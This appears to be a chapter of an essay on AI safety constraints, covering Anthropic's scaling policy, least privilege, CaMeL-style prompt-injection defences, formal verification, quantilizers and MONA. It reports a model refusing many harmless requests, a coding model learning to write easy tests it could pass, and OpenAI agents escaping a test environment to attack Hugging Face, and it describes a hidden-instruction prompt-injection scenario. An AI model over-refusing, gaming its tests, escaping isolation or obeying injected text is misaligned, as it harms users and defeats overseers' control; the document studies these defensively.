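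### How aviation learned from its mistakes

Airlines have commercial reasons to hide their mistakes, yet aviation has one of the best safety records of any industry. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident and told their company, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

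In 1976 the United States set up a confidential system for reporting such warnings. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to confess to the regulator that could punish them. NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can generally avoid a penalty, so honesty is in the pilot's own interest. Gans and Holden's proposal to give AI agents credit for truthful reports relies on the same incentive. After a crash, a separate agency that cannot fine anyone investigates and publishes the cause.

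The United States later went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major crash of one of its passenger airliners. Better engines and automatic warnings of nearby terrain explain much of that record, so it doesn't show what reporting achieved by itself. Aviation oversight can also be gamed. Boeing employees misled US regulators about new flight-control software on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Investigators traced the fault, and the regulator grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

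Aviation had several advantages over the English ambulance service. Its investigators gained nothing from a flattering result, whereas ambulance trusts reported on themselves. Pilots, airlines and regulators also deal with each other for decades, so a reputation for lying would hurt them. And a crash is impossible to hide, while a late ambulance is obvious only to the people waiting for it, and Volkswagen's emissions were invisible until outsiders measured them.

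Bevan and Hood suggest remedies that would give health care some of the same advantages: auditing the data, keeping the timing of checks unpredictable, and sending inspectors in person. They note that inspectors of American and Australian nursing homes rarely leave without a useful tip from a staff member.

These remedies work better on ordinary gaming than on a determined adversary. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistical check of death rates, applied to the old records, would have exposed him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think a doctor who knew the check's threshold would have kept the number of deaths below it, while the check would have cast suspicion on innocent colleagues.

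Schneier claims that every system of rules can be hacked, but that societies still function because they patch the rules of their tax codes, sports and elections. Legislators close loopholes, courts rule on what a law was meant to achieve, and sports bodies ban a trick before the next season. Schneier adds that when the rich and powerful find a hack, it often becomes accepted practice instead.

If Schneier is right, we can infer little about whether a rule will fail from the fact that it has a loophole. It matters more how much damage people do before somebody closes the loophole, and whether anyone can undo that damage. Seven years of excess diesel fumes harmed people's health, but society survived and improved the test. The hypothesis is most persuasive about harms that would leave nobody able to fix the rule.

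### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies' safety commitments are social measures that the companies impose on themselves. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, the company would need stricter safeguards before going further if a model reached a dangerous level of ability, for example in helping to make biological weapons. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause.

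Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that existing safeguards stayed in place, but some stronger planned ones, such as protecting models from theft by hostile states, became recommendations for the whole industry. In return, Anthropic promised to publish a list of non-binding safety goals and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

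Anthropic (2026) argued that the old policy had partly worked. It had pushed the company to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds turned out to be unclear. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Governments had also been slow to act, and one company might be unable to put some of the planned safeguards in place alone. An executive quoted by Semafor saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

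The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to game its own tests. Williams and Freund point out that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger huge costs or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Ambulance staff had the same motive when they answered a call ten seconds after the eight-minute target. Williams and Freund don't report that Anthropic ever acted on this incentive.

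Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in April 2026, quotes an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who had earlier called the conditions for pausing "very clear" and scolded a sceptic for doubting them. Oliver Habryka, a critic, recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The text had always allowed revisions, and since its second version it had let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. The essay objects that people relied on the impression of a firmer commitment, and that Anthropic benefited from this. Habryka still thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, and the essay credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the commitment.

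Anthropic openly changed the rule, much as Wales lowered its ambulance target, so this wasn't specification gaming. The episode supports the hypothesis's claim that commitments are unreliable when a company can revise them alone, but it is weaker evidence about laws, which a company can't repeal.

Nine months later Anthropic slowed down, although no commitment required it to. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining, the first and largest stage of building the next model, would start at least six weeks late, in January (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). He said that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He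 called six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees about the size of the effect. It estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The group expects more from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. That wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up while the research was being automated.

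These estimates don't establish whether the six weeks were worthwhile, because Anthropic's stated aim was to improve security and alignment, not to delay dangerous capabilities. The delay would be the same length whether a company used the time well or badly.

Anthropic's theory is that other companies will copy good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Those companies then take more interest in the practice. Reputation does influence institutions. In an experiment that Bevan and Hamblin describe, researchers published a ranking of some Wisconsin hospitals and sent others their results privately. The publicly ranked hospitals tried harder to improve, although the poor performers did not lose patients because of the ranking. But the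 researchers collected those results, whereas Anthropic mostly reports on itself. Williams and Freund say it will be "grading its own homework" unless outside reviewers do more.

Anthropic has since begun to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. In September, Karpf (2026) objected to this plan in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that bank supervisors, to whom Amodei had compared such evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei partly meets this objection in his November essay by calling for a law that would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block dangerous models. Until such a law exists, Anthropic gives evaluators this access voluntarily.

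## What can a hard technical constraint guarantee?

A hard technical constraint can guarantee that a system never does one particular thing, however capable it is and whatever its goal, but not that the system does its job well. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the hardware, the software and the people who set the constraint up. The constraint usually also reduces how much useful work the system does. One design that stops hostile text from steering AI agents lowered GPT-5.5's success rate on a set of industrial tasks from 87.5 to 82.1 per cent. With stricter rules, GPT-5.2 completed only 37.5 per cent of a set of banking tasks under the same design.

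Designers can remove an agent's access to something, prevent untrusted information from influencing its decisions, prove facts about its software, or limit how hard it optimises.

### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers ranked hard measures above social ones long before the question came up for AI. Their ranking, the hierarchy of controls, lists five ways to deal with a hazard at work, starting with the most effective:

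1. Elimination removes the hazard, for example by doing a job on the ground instead of on a roof.
2. Substitution replaces it with something less dangerous, such as a paint without toxic solvents.
3. Engineering controls put a barrier between people and the hazard, such as a saw guard that cuts the power when someone opens it.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, warning signs and rules.
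5. Protective equipment, such as gloves and goggles, comes last.

A read-only test file is an engineering control, and an instruction not to edit the tests is an administrative one. Elimination would mean deciding not to build an AI system, or not to give it a dangerous job.

The reasoning is that a machine guard protects workers even if they forget about it, while a rule protects them only if they follow it on every shift, even when tired. Sweden began requiring protective frames on new tractors in 1959, and over the next three decades the death rate from overturning tractors fell by well over 90 per cent. Johnny Dyreborg and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on preventing accidents at work and found that engineering controls generally reduced accidents more than other measures, particularly where workers did not have to decide whether to use them. Combinations of measures also worked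 well, especially if they included an engineering control.

This evidence applies only partly to AI. Engineers build guards for hazards they already understand, which makes guards look more effective than they would be against unfamiliar hazards. An optimiser may also gain from getting past a barrier, whereas a worker gains nothing from losing a finger. Workers do gain from bypassing a guard that slows the job down, and some of them disable it.

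### Removing access

The main principle for removing access is least privilege, which means that a program or user should have only the permissions the job requires. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* applies it to AI agents and adds that permissions should change with the task.

Companies rarely set employees' permissions task by task, because nobody could reset them that often. They gave permissions to whole job roles instead. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions each time. If the system never issues the agent a password for the customer database, the agent can't misuse that password, however good it is at evading rules.

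*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which designers can apply the principle. For the shop's complaints agent, they might look like this:

| Level | Limit on the shop's agent |
|---|---|
| Tools | It has no delete button |
| Steps | It can issue a refund only after opening the order |
| Details | A refund goes to the card that paid and is at most £20 |
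| Data | It sees the order but not the full card number |
| Delegation | A helper agent that translates complaints can't issue refunds |

Suppose the payment system also caps refunds at £500 a day. The agent can't give away more than that, even if it tries. This guarantee assumes that the payment system enforces the cap correctly, that the agent can't raise it, and that the agent has no other way to move money. The cap doesn't ensure that refunds go to customers who deserve them, and it can hold up honest claims. If a faulty product leads to 100 honest claims of £20 in one day, the agent can pay only 25 before a human has to step in.

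*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging authorization systems by the attacks they prevent and also by their wrongful refusals, delays and burden on users. These drawbacks help explain why least privilege is rare in practice, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports. Agents are useful because they can handle unexpected steps, which tempts developers to give them broad permissions at the start. Agents don't make up for this by restraining themselves. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), an earlier benchmark found that models often picked a more powerful tool than they needed, and more often after a temporary failure.

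Making a grader read-only is a narrow use of the same principle. It guarantees that the agent can't alter the grader's code, but not that the work is good. Thaman's tests of hardened environments showed that this kind of restriction can have almost no downside.

Cutting off the network is a much broader constraint. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. In November the company announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now runs without live internet access. If the isolation holds, a model in training can't attack an outside company or look up an answer online. It also can't practise on the live web, so developers have to supply saved pages or simulated websites to teach it to use the web. The restriction applies to training, and many users want the finished models to go online.

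Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes training as the first line of defence against a model with bad goals. The second line limits and monitors what the model can access, treating it like an employee who may be disloyal.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

An agent with minimal permissions can still misuse them. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent that reads it obeys them. Developers can train models to ignore such instructions, but training doesn't guarantee that they will.

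*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, a system that separates planning from reading. Suppose a manager asks an agent to send Julie a summary of the job applicants, and one applicant's record contains a hidden instruction to email all the records to a stranger.

1. A planning model sees the manager's request, but none of the records. It writes a short program: fetch the records, summarise them, send the summary to Julie.
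2. A second model reads the records and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each action it can apply a security policy, such as a ban on sending private data to anyone without permission to read it.

The hidden order may change the second model's output, but the program contains no step that emails a stranger. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines this guarantee as control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which of the planned branches the program follows, but it can't add a new one. It can still corrupt the content, for example by making the summary of a weak applicant too favourable. The security policies are meant to stop a different attack, which leaves the steps unchanged but alters the data they use, such as the address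 on a planned email.

The guarantee depends on the interpreter tracking data correctly. It also depends on the user's own request being trustworthy, as Tallam and Miller (2025) note in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. It covers a single agent and doesn't automatically extend to a team.

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this drop for newer models on two benchmarks that divide the work among several agents. They gave each agent its own CaMeL protection, without security policies.

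| Model | Industrial tasks, unprotected | Industrial tasks, CaMeL | Office and travel tasks, unprotected | Office and travel tasks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

Most of the loss comes from having to plan before seeing any data. If a record shows that the task needs an extra step, an ordinary agent can add it, but a CaMeL agent can only follow its program. Stronger models generally lost less, probably because their programs covered more of what the data might contain. Claude Fable 5's scores on the office and travel tasks are low partly because it refused many harmless requests.

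CaMeL cut the average share of successful attacks across five models from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. But GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any protection, so on this benchmark a trained disposition did as well as the constraint. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this result as immunity, because people who adapted their attacks in a large competition found some that worked on every leading model.

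CaMeL completes far fewer tasks when it enforces security policies. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands ran it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs without policies and 18 with them. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a rival system, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but finished only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw finished 59 and let few attacks through.

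A better design can reduce that loss. Garby and colleagues wrote a small programming language in which every value carries a label showing whether it is secret or untrusted. They proved a theorem called noninterference and checked the proof by computer. Roughly, an attacker who changes the untrusted inputs can't change the probabilities of the agent's protected actions, but may affect whether the program finishes. The developer still has to label the data correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools. Garby and colleagues' agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

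In both failures, the user had told the agent to pay a bill according to the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent could pay only because the language lets a program explicitly approve a piece of untrusted data. Without that feature, the attack failed, but so did legitimate tasks of the same kind. A rule about where data comes from treats a real bill and a forged one in the same place identically.

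CaMeL was built to defend against outsiders, while the exploitation hypothesis is mostly about the system itself. A planning model that cheats can write the cheat into its program, but the checks on the tools still apply. Garby and colleagues' theorem covers even a fully compromised planner, as long as its program doesn't approve any untrusted data. The protection against such a planner comes from limits on what the tools will do, much like the refund cap.

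### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro make the most ambitious claim for hard constraints. In their paper's subtitle, they call provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (AI with general abilities at least equal to a human's). They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since a computer also has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find that way.

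The argument is weaker than it looks. Failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists, and a system can be safe without anyone being able to prove it. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, but reply that people would then have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary could fake. That is a good reason to prefer proof where it is available, but it doesn't establish that every unproved system will fail, because a system may have a flaw that no one ever triggers.

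The practical case for relying on proofs is that they are easy to check. Finding a proof can require an enormous search, but one program that checks proofs in a standard system of mathematics is only 300 lines long. People still have to trust the checker, the hardware it runs on, and the statement that the proof establishes, but they don't have to trust, or even understand, the AI that wrote the proof.

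Tegmark and Omohundro would have AI write both the software and the proofs that their proposed hardware requires. They expect the most powerful systems to stop being neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Other AI systems would extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Doing this is a much bigger task than proving that a lock works, but the proposal depends on it if the aim is to control the AI itself and not just the machines around it.

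### A guarantee relative to a model

A proof about software covers what happens inside the computer. To cover harm outside it, the proof also needs a description of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three components and rates versions of each by how much safety they would provide.

| Component | Purpose | Weak version | Strong version |
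|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts the effects of the AI's actions | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of human judges | Precise rules in a formal language |
| Verifier | Shows that the AI meets the specification | Improvised tests | A proof, or a reliable upper limit on the chance of failure |

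The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose a proof shows that the AI meets its specification for n steps, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The AI then meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model is wrong once in a million steps, a proof covering 1,000 steps gives 99.9 per cent confidence. If it is wrong once in a thousand steps, confidence in the same proof falls to 37 per cent. Both figures are lower limits, because many errors in the model would do no harm.

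Some specifications need hardly any model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, and a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. At the other extreme, verifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a definition of harm and a model that predicts what people do with the advice. The framework doesn't need precise predictions of human behaviour, because the model can list everything a person might do and the verifier can check that the AI stays safe in every case. But a longer list makes it harder for any useful action to pass.

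The framework also requires a specification that the AI can satisfy completely. For example, an agent can fully meet the goal of keeping a reactor below 300 degrees, but if its goal is to make the reactor as safe as possible, it always has a reason to do more. Using goals that can be fully met removes some of the pressure to game the specification, much like the caps that titotal suggested.

A common objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI able to carry out elaborate plans reliably must itself have a good model of the world, so such models are possible if AI is dangerous. This reply is only partly convincing, because a verifier's model must cover everything the AI might do, while an attacker's only has to be accurate about one plan. Their second, stronger answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions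 about the world, and writing them down in a model at least lets people criticise them.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind think very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and they doubt that approaches with strong theoretical guarantees will be ready in time. They therefore favour measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods.

### What happens when proofs become cheap

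Until recently, the obvious objection to proof was the amount of work it took. The best-known verified operating-system kernel, seL4, has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and proving it correct took about 20 person-years. A kernel is the core program that controls what other software can access, so a verified one is a good foundation for confining an AI agent.

AI has reduced the human labour needed for formal verification. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes giving whole lemmas to an ordinary coding agent, Claude Code, without prescribing how to prove them. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a much larger project, in which many such agents worked in parallel to verify xv6, a small operating system. They produced 1.6 million lines for the proof checker Rocq. Most of these lines are proofs, which no one needs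 to read as long as Rocq accepts them and they establish the intended theorem.

The project also guards against an obvious way to game a proof, which is to assume something false. An automatic report lists every axiom the main theorem depends on, so people can concentrate on that list and the theorem itself, and ignore the million or more lines in between.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't help anyone decide what to prove. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) explains that a specification that is too weak can certify a faulty program, while one that is too strong can reject a correct one. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

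*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes the same shift in practice. When AI agents wrote a large collection of security software with machine-checked proofs, the hard part became writing and reviewing the right specification. Human reviewers and ordinary tests caught mistakes that the proofs missed. Proofs can also leave out details of the real machine. *AutoSpec* (2026), which tests how well agents verify existing programs, notes that its proofs apply to a mathematical translation of each program, not to the exact calculations the computer performs.

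Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of specifications, with AI helping to make sure they include everything important. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two of them disagree. A person can judge a concrete disagreement more easily than a page of logic. But the AI would then influence the specifications, which are the one part of the process that no proof covers.

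Proofs have become easier to produce, which matters most to the hypothesis when the specification is short. For example, it is now far more realistic to prove that a sandbox keeps an agent away from certain files, but proving that the agent does good work inside the sandbox is no easier unless someone can define good work.

### Limiting how hard a system optimises

A different approach leaves dangerous options in place but limits the pressure towards them. Jessica Taylor proposed one such design, the quantilizer, in 2016. It starts from a base distribution, which is a range of plans with known probabilities, such as the plans people would normally come up with. It ranks these plans by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, whereas an ordinary optimiser chooses the plan with the highest score.

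Suppose q is 0.01, so the system picks from the top 1 per cent, and that one ordinary plan in a million would cause a catastrophe. Picking from the top 1 per cent can make any given plan at most 100 times more likely, so

risk ≤ base risk / q = 0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001

A quantilizer's chance of catastrophe is at most one in ten thousand, which it reaches only if every catastrophic plan scores in the top 1 per cent. An ordinary optimiser has no such limit, because it will always choose a catastrophic plan if that plan scores highest. The quantilizer's limit holds whatever is wrong with the score, even if nobody knows what the flaw is.

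A smaller q allows stronger optimisation but weakens the guarantee. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, answers from the top 1 per cent have an average real value of about 1.9. If q falls to 0.0001, the average rises to about 2.8, but the limit on the risk loosens to one in a hundred.

The base distribution also has to be safe, and this is hard to establish. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one plan in a million is catastrophic, a tester would need about three million plans without a catastrophe. Even a risk of one in ten thousand per decision gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe over 10,000 independent decisions. The guarantee also disappears if the system applies the method separately to each step of a long plan. If each of ten steps can multiply the probability of a bad sequence by 100, the total factor can reach 100¹⁰, which is too large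 to rule anything out.

MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, limits optimisation across multiple steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action earns credit for later rewards, so a system can learn to set up an exploit several steps ahead. MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful the action is likely to be.

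One MONA experiment used a coding model that wrote its own tests and code to pass them. Ordinary training rewarded the model for writing tests that its code later passed, so it learned to write easy ones. MONA based the reward for writing tests on the overseer's opinion of them, so easy tests earned no extra reward when the code passed.

MONA removes the reward for multi-step schemes that an overseer wouldn't approve of, but it isn't a guarantee. The model can still cheat within a single step or write tests that merely look good to the overseer. It is also still able to carry out a longer scheme, so MONA trains a disposition rather than imposing a hard constraint. MONA also prevents the system from learning good strategies whose value the overseer fails to see. For example, an expert judging each move might well have rejected the unconventional Go move that won the game.

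Maier and colleagues want a firm limit on optimisation for general-purpose AI. But if, as they argue, nobody can predict when optimisation will start to do harm, nobody can show that a particular limit is below that point. A limit would reduce the risk, but it would not guarantee safety without something like the quantilizer's assumption about a safe starting point.

A regulator would also have to decide what to cap. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that limiting the length of edits to a prompt doesn't limit the change in behaviour, since one added line can change it a great deal. A limit on computing power has a similar weakness if a small amount of training can uncover a bad exploit. A uniform cap also restricts a model searching for a new drug as much as one searching for a flaw in its grader. Quantilizers share this drawback, while MONA avoids part of it by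 leaving the system free to optimise hard within each step.

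## How do hard technical constraints fail?

Hard technical constraints fail in four main ways. They can permit something their designers didn't want, rest on a wrong model of the world, contain a fault, or annoy people into switching them off. The exploitation hypothesis explains the first kind of failure best and the last kind worst. An example of the last kind occurred in 1974, when new American cars would not start until people used their seat belts. Many drivers disabled the device, and Congress ended the requirement.

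| Failure | What goes wrong | What an optimiser adds |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gap | The constraint works as written but allows a harmful action | It searches for whatever the wording allows |
| Wrong model | A proof relies on a false assumption about the world | It moves towards cases where the assumption is false, if they score well |
| Faulty implementation | The constraint is missing or differs from the design | It may find the fault before the designers do |
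| Removal | People disable the constraint because it costs too much | Little, unless it can influence those people |

If exploitation is fundamental, the first three failures should become more common or more serious as systems grow more capable. Removal should depend mostly on how much trouble the constraint causes.

### A theft that the code allowed

In May 2016 an investment fund called The DAO ("decentralized autonomous organization") raised more than $150 million on Ethereum, a blockchain on which people can run programs, called smart contracts, that hold money. The DAO's smart contract controlled who could withdraw money and how much. Under the fund's published terms, the code took precedence over any description of it.

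On 17 June somebody took about a third of the fund's money, worth some $60 million (Morris, 2016, *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*). Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again*, compares the flaw to a cash machine that checks the balance, pays out, and only then updates the account. The attacker found a way to withdraw again before the update. Someone with a balance of 100 could make 30 withdrawals and leave with 3,000, because the recorded balance would still be 100 each time.

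Ethereum had run the program correctly. The Ethereum Foundation, in *Critical update re DAO vulnerability* (2016), assured users that the flaw affected only the fund and that Ethereum was "perfectly safe". A letter posted to the nettime mailing list (2016), purportedly from the attacker, described the withdrawals as the use of an "explicitly coded feature" and cited the fund's terms. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) came close to accepting that defence. The fund had no specification apart from its code for the withdrawals to violate.

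A short rule that nobody may withdraw more than their balance would have prevented this theft. But Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, doubted that such rules could cover everything. Two days after the theft, he argued in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (2016) that all such losses come from a difference between what a program does and what people intended, and that intentions are too complex to write down in full. Even a ban on stealing 10,000 ether, Ethereum's currency, is hard to define, because the fund might have approved that payment for real work, or somebody might have rigged the approval. Buterin compared the problem to a superintelligent AI that searches its instructions for any way to get a better score.

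The DAO is therefore good evidence that search finds specification gaps, and finding this one didn't take superhuman ability. One of Sirer's colleagues had warned about this type of flaw in 2014, and the designer of the programming language had reviewed the fund's code. Sirer now expects AI to find such flaws faster than people can fix them. However, Buterin also recommended proving narrow properties, such as that a buyer always receives either the goods or a full refund. Such a constraint can hold even though no theorem can establish that a fund treats its investors fairly.

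Investors got their money back because of a delay in the code and a collective decision. The stolen ether had to stay in a new fund for about four weeks before the attacker could spend it, which gave Ethereum's users time to respond. *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) explained that no single body, including the foundation, could decide to reverse the theft. The people running the network had to choose which version of its software to use. On 20 July most switched to a version that moved about 12 million ether, including some that friendly hackers had taken for safekeeping, to a contract that repaid investors. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that roughly 85 per cent of the miners, whose computers process transactions, supported the change. A minority kept the old version, now called Ethereum Classic.

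On the day of the theft, Hacking Distributed asked how smart contracts would be better than paper ones if people could reverse them. The code constrained each user only as long as most of the network agreed to run it. People reversed the theft by agreeing to change the code, which fits poorly with Sirer's conclusion that technology "only cares about code".

### Proofs and the physical world

A smart contract deals mostly with other software, which its designers can describe exactly. People designing constraints on AI in the physical world can't describe the AI's surroundings as exactly. *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) distinguishes four levels: the property people want, the specification, the implementation, and reality. Each step from one level to the next can introduce an error.

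Engineers formally verified part of the computer system that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This checked the logic of their design for every permitted input, but it couldn't rule out a broken transistor or a failed parachute. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. If every failure had a single cause, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

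Living things are even harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed machines that would not make DNA without a proof of safety, and Hatfield-Dodds objected that this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells and an infection can take far longer to do harm.

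Omohundro later replied that they had never meant a machine to work out for itself which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. The original paper had described designs "provably safe for humans", so the critics' reading was reasonable. The narrower proposal avoids their objection, but it relies on the board to get the list right.

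Nora Ammann, who worked with Dalrymple on the framework for guaranteed safe AI, argues more generally in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model does not have to be exact, as long as everything it rules out really is impossible. For example, engineers can prove that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without knowing what it will be. Similarly, they could reject a virus unless they can show that none of its proteins could let it into a human cell. This test wouldn't need a simulation of the body, but Ammann accepts that it would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

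Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's essay, called it "risible" to claim that such cautious models could be informative enough to prove anything important. A model that allows every outcome is never wrong, but no useful action can pass a safety check based on it. They disagree about how much useful work is possible with a model that is inexact but still rules out some outcomes, and Hatfield-Dodds asked for a working demonstration rather than more argument. Ammann concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, and expects it to work better for electricity grids and supply chains.

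Ammann also wants a second defence in case the model is wrong. A monitor would compare the model's predictions with what happens, and hand control to a simpler, more cautious system if they diverge. The verifier would then have to prove only that the cautious system could still recover after the next couple of steps, which is much easier than proving that an ambitious plan is safe to the end. Hatfield-Dodds likes the monitor but points out that nobody would need it if the guarantee were real. That is a fair objection to the word "guaranteed", but not to the design. However, the monitor can react only to errors that show up in its measurements before the damage is done.

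Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental. Young proves that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. But engineers don't have to solve every case. Omohundro responds to similar objections by arguing that engineers can build systems whose safety is easy to verify and reject the rest.

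Formal methods are better at protecting a particular thing from an AI than at showing that the AI is harmless. Proving that a program resists attack requires a description of that program, but proving that an AI can't harm anything else requires a description of everything it might touch, including faults that nobody has discovered. An ordinary request from the AI could trigger such a fault in a distant database.

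### Isolation that was never there

A correct specification and an accurate model don't help if the constraint isn't in place. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had first escaped a test environment meant to isolate them, and the company found out roughly a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The hypothesis predicts that a fault will stay harmless for less time when an optimiser is looking for a way through. A fault can go unnoticed for years if nobody triggers it, but a system that makes thousands of attempts at a task may find it. The hypothesis isn't needed to explain why faults exist, because engineers leave them in systems whether or not anyone exploits them.

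A verified constraint can still fail, because a proof can't show that the real machine matches the one it describes. The real machine may have a manufacturing defect or a deliberate back door. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Inspectors would need continuing access to the hardware, the software and the tools used to build them, which companies may be unwilling to give. This access can also create new security risks.

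Implementation faults are still the easiest of the four failures to fix. If a test shows that a supposedly isolated computer can reach the internet, engineers know what to repair, whereas a specification gap may force them to reconsider what they wanted. Buterin recommended standard components so that programmers wouldn't each write their own version of the same safeguard and make their own mistakes. But a flaw in a standard component affects every system that uses it.

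### The car that would not start

People can remove a constraint even when it works. In 1972 US regulators began requiring most new cars to have a buzzer that warned people who left their seat belts off. Drivers silenced it by fastening the belt behind the seat or tying a knot in it. For 1974 models the regulators therefore required an interlock, which prevented the engine from starting unless people sat down and then pulled out or fastened their belts. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) says the interlock was meant to defeat both tricks.

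Westefeld and Phillips (1975), in *Safety Belt Interlock System*, measured seat belt use in 19 cities. In February 1974, 64 per cent of drivers and front-seat passengers in new cars with the interlock wore both lap and shoulder belts. By November, this had fallen to 41 per cent. In 1973 models, which had only a buzzer, it stayed between 3 and 6 per cent.

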